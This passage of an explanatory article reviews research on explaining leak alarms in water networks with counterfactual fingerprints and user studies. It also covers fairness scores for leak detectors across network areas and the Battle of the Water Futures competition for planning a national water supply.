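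The classifier has only two labels, leak and sensor fault, so it assigns one of them even to false alarms and to events outside the training data, such as a faulty valve or unusually high water use. The operator then receives a diagnosis with two fingerprints to support it. The researchers propose letting the classifier decline to label unfamiliar events. The present method explains each time step separately, so a leak that lasts for weeks would produce a new fingerprint at every alarm. The researchers also propose computing one fingerprint for the whole period.

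### Do explanations improve decisions?

An explanation builds justified trust if it helps operators accept correct alarms and reject false ones. *Interpretable Event Diagnosis* did not test this and calls an evaluation with users an "essential next step". No test of the fingerprints with water operators appears to have been published since. A more recent alternative, *Explainable Fuzzy GNNs for Leak Detection in Water Distribution Networks* (2026), explains predicted leak locations with rules instead of counterfactuals. It also says only that its explanations could help hydraulic engineers.

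Only 7 per cent of papers that propose methods for generating counterfactuals include any evaluation with users, according to *Improving understanding and trust in AI* (Röber, Goedhart and colleagues, 2026).

Hammer's group has tested counterfactuals on people, though not in waterworks. In *Let's Go to the Alien Zoo* (2022), Kuhl, Artelt and Hammer asked paid online participants to feed a pack of aliens by choosing among five plants. The game had 12 rounds, and after every second round some participants saw which choices would have worked better. In the harder of two experiments, with 39 participants in the analysis, nobody without this help finished with more than two aliens, the minimum pack size, while those who received it improved. In the easier experiment, with 43 participants in the analysis, some people learned without counterfactuals, but those who received them still did better.

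This is good evidence that people can learn from counterfactuals, but the game left out the operator's main difficulty, which is judging whether an alarm is correct. In the game, the model determined how fast the pack grew, so an explanation of the model was always true of the aliens' diet. A leak detector can be wrong about the pipes, and an operator can be given a counterfactual for a false alarm as easily as for a correct one.

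Explanations drawn only from the archive may not be the most helpful kind. In *Keep Your Friends Close and Your Counterfactuals Closer*, Kuhl, Artelt and Hammer (2022) used a similar game to compare the closest possible counterfactuals with ones taken only from the training data, a restriction that also applies to event fingerprints. They expected the restricted kind to help more. Among the 74 participants they analysed, those who received the closest counterfactuals did better in the last two rounds, although both groups rated the explanations about equally useful. The effect was small, and the players were novices who did not know what a normal alien diet looked like. Operators know what a normal morning looks like, so a real past record may well be more useful to them.

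Closeness also does not reliably predict which explanation people prefer. In a pilot with 20 online workers, *Designing User-Centric Metrics for Evaluation of Counterfactual Explanations* (2025) found that participants preferred the closest counterfactual in only 64 per cent of cases. A Bielefeld study, *Do Metrics for Counterfactual Explanations Align with User Perception?* (2026), compared standard metrics with people's ratings on three datasets and found generally weak correlations. A fingerprint that scores well on such metrics may therefore still be a poor explanation for an operator.

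The closest evidence from real operators comes from the Swedish pulp and paper industry and supports using past records. For *Designing Explainable and Counterfactual-Based AI Interfaces for Operators in Process Industries*, Zhang, Methnani and colleagues (2025) interviewed and observed ten control-room operators. When a process went wrong and the cause was not obvious, the operators already searched for similar situations from weeks, months or even a year earlier. The researchers therefore built a prototype that showed five historical records as counterfactuals, next to a ranking of sensors by importance to the forecast.

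Five operators tried the prototype at their plant. Four said that the two kinds of explanation together helped them most to understand the forecasts. They also wanted to know more about each historical record, such as its date and any outside influences, because they could not judge from sensor values alone whether the situations were alike. A water operator would probably want the same information, because it matters a good deal whether the "normal" record comes from a working day or a public holiday. But the study did not measure whether the operators made better decisions, and some sensors in the prototype had the wrong names.

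Röber and colleagues tested how explanations affect decisions in an experiment with 236 people who estimated house prices with the help of an AI model. Compared with no explanation, ordinary counterfactuals, which give a single alternative value for each feature, did not significantly increase the accuracy of the estimates or how often people relied on the model. Counterfactuals that gave a range of values increased both. However, the difference between ranges and single values was not statistically significant, and the effect on reliance disappeared when the researchers hid three of the ten features.

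Event fingerprints use single values, but a range would be easy to add. In the faulty-sensor example, the display could show that any reading from B between 47.5 and 48.7 metres would not have raised the alarm. The operator could then also see how far outside the normal range the reading was. However, relying more on a model is an improvement only when its predictions are good enough to justify it. In the house-price experiment they usually were, since people tended to make larger errors when they relied on their own judgment.

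Telling people afterwards whether the AI was right may matter more than the form of the explanation. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, re-analysed 74 studies in which people worked with AI. Where people received explanations but never learned the correct answers, people and AI together did 0.31 standard deviations worse than the better of the two alone. Where people received both, the pair tended to do better, by 0.3 standard deviations, though the true difference could be zero. These are comparisons between different studies, so something other than feedback may explain the difference.

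The framework in *Interpretable Event Diagnosis* ends with a feedback step in which the operator labels the event for the system, whereas Berger and colleagues are concerned with feedback to the person. In a waterworks, the operator gets that feedback when a crew digs and finds either a leak or an intact pipe, perhaps weeks after the alarm. If the operator dismissed the alarm, the feedback may never come. A utility that introduces fingerprints should therefore also have crews check a sample of dismissed alarms and tell the operators what they found.

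## Checking fairness between districts, regions and generations

A utility can use the same leak detector everywhere and still serve some districts much better than others. A leak far from any sensor barely changes the readings, so people living nearby may wait longer for a repair. Strotherm and Hammer were, as far as they knew, the first to treat this as a question of fairness, in a paper released in 2023. Strotherm, Ashraf and Hammer (2024), in *Fairness-enhancing classification methods for non-binary sensitive features*, developed the theory further and extended the tests from the small Hanoi network to L-Town.

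### Comparing areas of the network

Research on fair machine learning usually compares men with women, or one ethnic group with another. Pressure sensors don't record such attributes, but each junction supplies a particular set of customers, so Strotherm and Hammer treat parts of the network as the protected groups. They test whether the detector works equally well wherever the leak is. They divide each network into three areas because treating every junction as a separate group would not scale to large networks.

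For each area k, the detection rate Rₖ is the share of readings during a leak in that area for which the detector raises an alarm. Two scores compare these rates:

- The disparate impact score is the lowest Rₖ divided by the highest. A score of 1 means equal detection. The usual minimum of 0.8 comes from a rule of thumb in US hiring law, under which no group's pass rate should fall below 80 per cent of the highest group's.
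- The equal opportunity score is the highest Rₖ minus the lowest, so 0 means equal detection.

In most applications these scores measure different things, because disparate impact counts all positive decisions and equal opportunity counts only those for people who qualified. Suppose 90 per cent of one group and 50 per cent of another qualify for a loan, and a bank approves exactly those people. Its disparate impact score is 0.56, which looks unfair, but its equal opportunity score is a perfect 0.

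With leaks this difference disappears. A leak's location exists only when there is a leak, so every reading that belongs to an area is a reading with a leak, and every alarm among those readings is correct. Both scores therefore use the same rates, and

equal opportunity score = (1 − disparate impact score) × highest Rₖ

Anyone who knows the highest rate can calculate the disparate impact score from the equal opportunity score, or the reverse, but the two scores can still rank results differently. In the table below, Hanoi's 5-centimetre leaks have the worst disparate impact score of the three sizes but the best equal opportunity score. Both papers mostly report disparate impact, and they go slightly too far in concluding that one score is enough.

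| Network and leak diameter | Accuracy | Highest rate | Lowest rate | Disparate impact | Equal opportunity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hanoi, 5 cm | 0.6223 | 84.68% | 48.80% | 0.5763 | 0.3588 |
| Hanoi, 10 cm | 0.7998 | 99.83% | 63.72% | 0.6383 | 0.3611 |
| Hanoi, 15 cm | 0.8837 | 100% | 64.02% | 0.6402 | 0.3598 |
| L-Town, 1.9 cm | 0.7034 | 89.35% | 48.28% | 0.5404 | 0.4107 |
| L-Town, 2.3 cm | 0.8346 | 100% | 66.52% | 0.6652 | 0.3348 |
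| L-Town, 2.7 cm | 0.8476 | 100% | 42.54% | 0.4254 | 0.5746 |

The scores are calculated from the rates beside them (the 2024 paper misprints the first equal opportunity score as 0.3558). The researchers set the thresholds by hand. They used linear virtual sensors on Hanoi and a graph neural network on L-Town.

In the last row, an overall accuracy of 0.8476 hides a large difference between areas. The detector raised an alarm for all the leak readings in the best-served area but for only 42.54 per cent in the worst-served. That makes the disparate impact score 0.4254 ÷ 1 = 0.4254 and the equal opportunity score 1 − 0.4254 = 0.5746. None of the six rows reaches a disparate impact score of 0.8. Bigger leaks are easier to detect overall, but on L-Town detection is also most unequal for the biggest leaks.

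However, 42.54 per cent is a share of readings, not of leaks. L-Town's readings are five minutes apart, so if the missed readings are scattered, the operator still gets an alarm soon after each leak starts. If the detector finds some leaks at every reading and never finds others, some households get no alarm. Which of these is true matters more to residents than the score, but the published rates are consistent with both.

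### Tuning the thresholds for fairness

The remedy in both papers leaves the virtual sensors alone and has a computer search for better alarm thresholds, in one of two ways:

- It maximises accuracy under a fairness limit. The limit applies to the covariance between alarms and leaks in each area, a measure of how strongly the two occur together. No area's covariance may be further from zero than a constant c.
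- It maximises the disparate impact score under an accuracy limit. Accuracy must be at least (1 − λ) times the best that the search can find when it ignores fairness.

A version of the second approach did best among the ten Strotherm, Ashraf and Hammer compared. It is also easier to use, because λ is the fraction of accuracy the utility is willing to give up.

When the covariance limit c is too small, the search can jump to a detector that raises an alarm at every reading. The papers attribute this to the search's sensitivity to c, but a more basic reason is that alarms and leaks are supposed to occur together. If half the readings contain a leak and the leaks are spread evenly over three areas, a perfect detector's alarms have a covariance of 1/12, or about 0.08, with leaks in each area. Any limit below that excludes this detector, even though it treats every area alike.

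Both approaches also need training examples of leaks in every area, labelled with their locations. In practice, these leaks are simulated. Once trained, the detector does not use the location. The researchers argue that it can therefore avoid both legal kinds of discrimination: treating a group differently on purpose, and applying a neutral rule that puts one group at a disadvantage.

On the Hanoi network, most of the methods reached a disparate impact score of about 0.8 while losing 0.03 to 0.06 points of accuracy. Accuracy fell to 0.5 at perfect equality, because the search ended with a detector that always raises an alarm. It catches every leak in every area but is wrong about every reading without a leak, and those readings were half of the data.

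On L-Town, reaching a disparate impact score of about 0.8 lowered accuracy by roughly 0.1 points for 1.9-centimetre leaks and 0.01 for 2.3-centimetre leaks. With thresholds optimised for accuracy alone, the detector already found 2.7-centimetre leaks almost perfectly and almost equally in all areas, so the fairness method raised the disparate impact score by only about 0.015.

The worst result in the table came mostly from badly chosen thresholds. Hanoi has three thresholds and L-Town has 33, which is a lot to set correctly by hand. A utility that finds its detector unfair should first check whether it is badly tuned before giving up any accuracy. A detector that caught every leak without false alarms would be perfectly fair, and fairness and accuracy conflict only where leaks are hard to distinguish from normal operation.

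The computer search can get stuck on a mediocre set of thresholds. On L-Town, the fairness method worked properly only when it started from thresholds already tuned for accuracy. Training also takes longer on larger networks.

### Is equal detection the right goal?

A detector can improve on both fairness scores by catching fewer leaks in the best-served area. One that catches 40 per cent of leak readings everywhere gets a perfect disparate impact score, while one that catches 100 per cent in one area and 70 per cent in another fails the 0.8 test. On the Hanoi network, however, detection improved in the worst-served area, and some methods raised the average rate in all three areas. If accuracy still fell when detection improved everywhere, false alarms must have increased. In those cases the fairer detector caused more unnecessary call-outs, and operators who get too many of them may stop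 taking alarms seriously.

Neither score measures where false alarms occur. A stricter standard called equalised odds also compares false alarm rates, but Strotherm, Ashraf and Hammer point out that it cannot apply here, because when there is no leak, there is no leak location and so no area to assign the false alarm to. In practice, a false alarm still sends a crew to a particular place. A utility could count false alarms by the sensor that triggered them, which would at least show which areas have their streets dug up unnecessarily.

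Areas are also a poor substitute for social groups. L-Town's score would be the same whether the worst-served area were the richest or the poorest. The score also depends on where the boundaries run. One of the three areas contains 661 of the 785 nodes, enough to hide a badly served neighbourhood. A leak in one area can also lower the pressure in the next. The researchers had no data for comparing poor and rich neighbourhoods, but a utility with such data could do so, because the definitions allow other groups and even several characteristics at once.

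The 2024 paper acknowledges that in practice the priority is to find as many leaks as possible without false alarms, and that fairness matters more in other parts of the water supply. Both papers rightly leave the trade-off to policymakers, but a council could do little with a disparate impact score alone. It would also need to know how many days longer a leak runs in the worst-served district, and how many extra call-outs would close the gap.

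### Planning a national water supply for 75 years

Even if a model detects leaks equally well everywhere, planners must still decide which region gets new pipes and who pays for them. The project took up those questions in a competition, the Battle of the Water Futures, which ended at a conference in Paphos, Cyprus, in May 2026. According to WDSA/CCWI's *Program Booklet* (2026), Hammer gave a plenary lecture there on how to turn explainability, fairness and robustness, which she considers the main requirements of the EU's AI Act, into mathematical objectives that researchers can test on specific models.

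All four project leaders helped write the competition's problem. In *The Battle of the Water Futures*, Zanutto, Michalopoulos and colleagues (2025) ask teams to plan a hypothetical national water grid for the Netherlands up to the end of the century. The main aim is to keep the regional utilities supplied and solvent. Cutting emissions and being fair to different regions and generations are secondary. Teams can open and close water sources, lay pipes, and install pumps and solar panels. They also set water prices and divide a national budget among the utilities.

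The organisers built the problem around deep uncertainty. A desalination plant expected to take five years to build, for example, could take ten. The national statistics agency gives a range for the future population, but a war or mass migration after a climate disaster could push the real figure outside that range. Without agreed probabilities, a planner cannot average over the possible futures to find the plan with the best expected result.

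Engineers have developed several responses. A staged plan spreads construction over phases. A robust plan allows for uncertainty within a single design, while a flexible one prepares several alternatives in advance and follows whichever fits events. Both require planners to list the possible futures at the start, so they can fail when something unlisted happens. To deal with this, an adaptive plan changes as evidence comes in and avoids commitments that rule out other options. Zanutto and colleagues write that nobody had systematically tested these approaches against each other, and the competition was meant to provide a common test.

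It had three stages of 25 years. In each one, the teams submitted a plan and the organisers simulated it against a future they had kept secret. The teams then received new data and an account of what had happened, and revised their plans for the next 25 years.

### Fairness as an affordable bill

The organisers judged plans on debt, emissions, reliability and affordability. For each utility and year, the affordability measure is

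affordability = (fixed charge + price per cubic metre × lifeline volume) ÷ income

The lifeline volume is the minimum amount of water a person needs. Income here means disposable income at the 20th percentile, the level that a fifth of the utility's households fall below. A lower result is better.

In an invented example, two regions have the same water prices, a fixed charge of 80 euros a year plus 1.20 euros per cubic metre. A household of two that needs 50 litres per person a day uses 36.5 cubic metres a year and pays 123.80 euros. This is 0.62 per cent of its income if it earns 20,000 euros a year, but 0.77 per cent for a household in the poorer region that earns 16,000 euros. To make the burden equal, the poorer region's utility would have to charge about 25 euros less a year and recover that revenue from another source.

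The affordability measure compares bills with incomes, so the same price everywhere can be unfair, whereas the leak scores measure only whether every area gets the same service. A team could help poorer regions by giving them more of the national budget, and one of the ready-made rules does that. Another favours regions with fewer people. There is also no equivalent of the 0.8 minimum, as Zanutto and colleagues ask only for "reasonable equity across utilities".

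The measure does not cover people well below the 20th percentile. The published income data are averages for whole municipalities, so they probably miss poor households in rich towns. Because the formula counts only essential water, a team could also improve its result by cutting the fixed charge and raising the price per cubic metre, which would hurt large families who need more than the minimum.

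There is no separate formula for fairness between generations. The measure can show that water takes a larger share of income in 2090 than in 2030, but a plan can also shift costs to later customers through debt. When a utility runs short of money, it automatically issues bonds, which later customers repay with interest. This is reasonable if the money paid for a pipe they still use, but much less reasonable if it only kept earlier bills low. The evaluation counts the debt remaining at the end of the plan, regardless of what the money was for.

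People still have to decide how much debt to accept in return for a lower bill, and Koundouri's economics addresses that decision. In her own plenary lecture, she called for planners to design policy with the people it affects and to include social risks in financial decisions. WDSA/CCWI also lists a talk by her group on fair water pricing, which draws on living labs, where researchers try out ideas with residents and local organisations.

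Another talk, which she wrote with Panagiotis Samartzis and others, concerned ambiguity aversion, the tendency to prefer known odds to unknown ones. In a classic example by Daniel Ellsberg, many people would rather bet on an urn with 50 red and 50 black balls than on one with an unknown mixture, whichever colour they bet on. A water planner with this tendency might keep choosing familiar wells over a desalination plant with an uncertain building time, even when the plant is the better choice. The talk's title mentions a new form of Bayesian training, which presumably teaches people to assign probabilities and update them. Assigning probabilities is difficult under deep uncertainty, but the training could still help planners learn from each 25-year stage.

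### What the teams learned

Twelve teams presented plans, according to KWR's *Picking our battles* (2026). Their methods ranged from engineers' rules of thumb to autonomous AI agents. One of these agents came second, although its makers had to add a fair amount of engineering for this problem.

Some teams regretted investments they could not undo. The rules prevented them from reopening a water source once they had closed it. As the organisers intended, more construction did not always help. KWR concludes that water systems need adaptability more than accurate forecasts.

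Its main evidence is that teams that tried to predict inflation underestimated it 72 per cent of the time. This shows that their forecasts were biased in one direction, but it is weak evidence about how well anyone can forecast real inflation, because the organisers invented the future scenario and had suggested 2 per cent a year as a reasonable starting assumption in the problem description.

Testing every plan against one secret future is also a weak check of robustness, because a plan can do well by luck. Savić says he wants designs that work across many futures, and checking that would mean running the same plans against many of them. The organisers' simulator allows this because users can change its input files.

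The clearest finding about fairness is that teams that kept debt low often had to make water less affordable. The teams set quite different priorities because they did not know in advance whether the public would care more about debt or affordability, and because public expectations changed during the competition. KWR is keeping the final scores for a research paper, so it is not yet public whether the highest-ranked plans were also the fairer ones.
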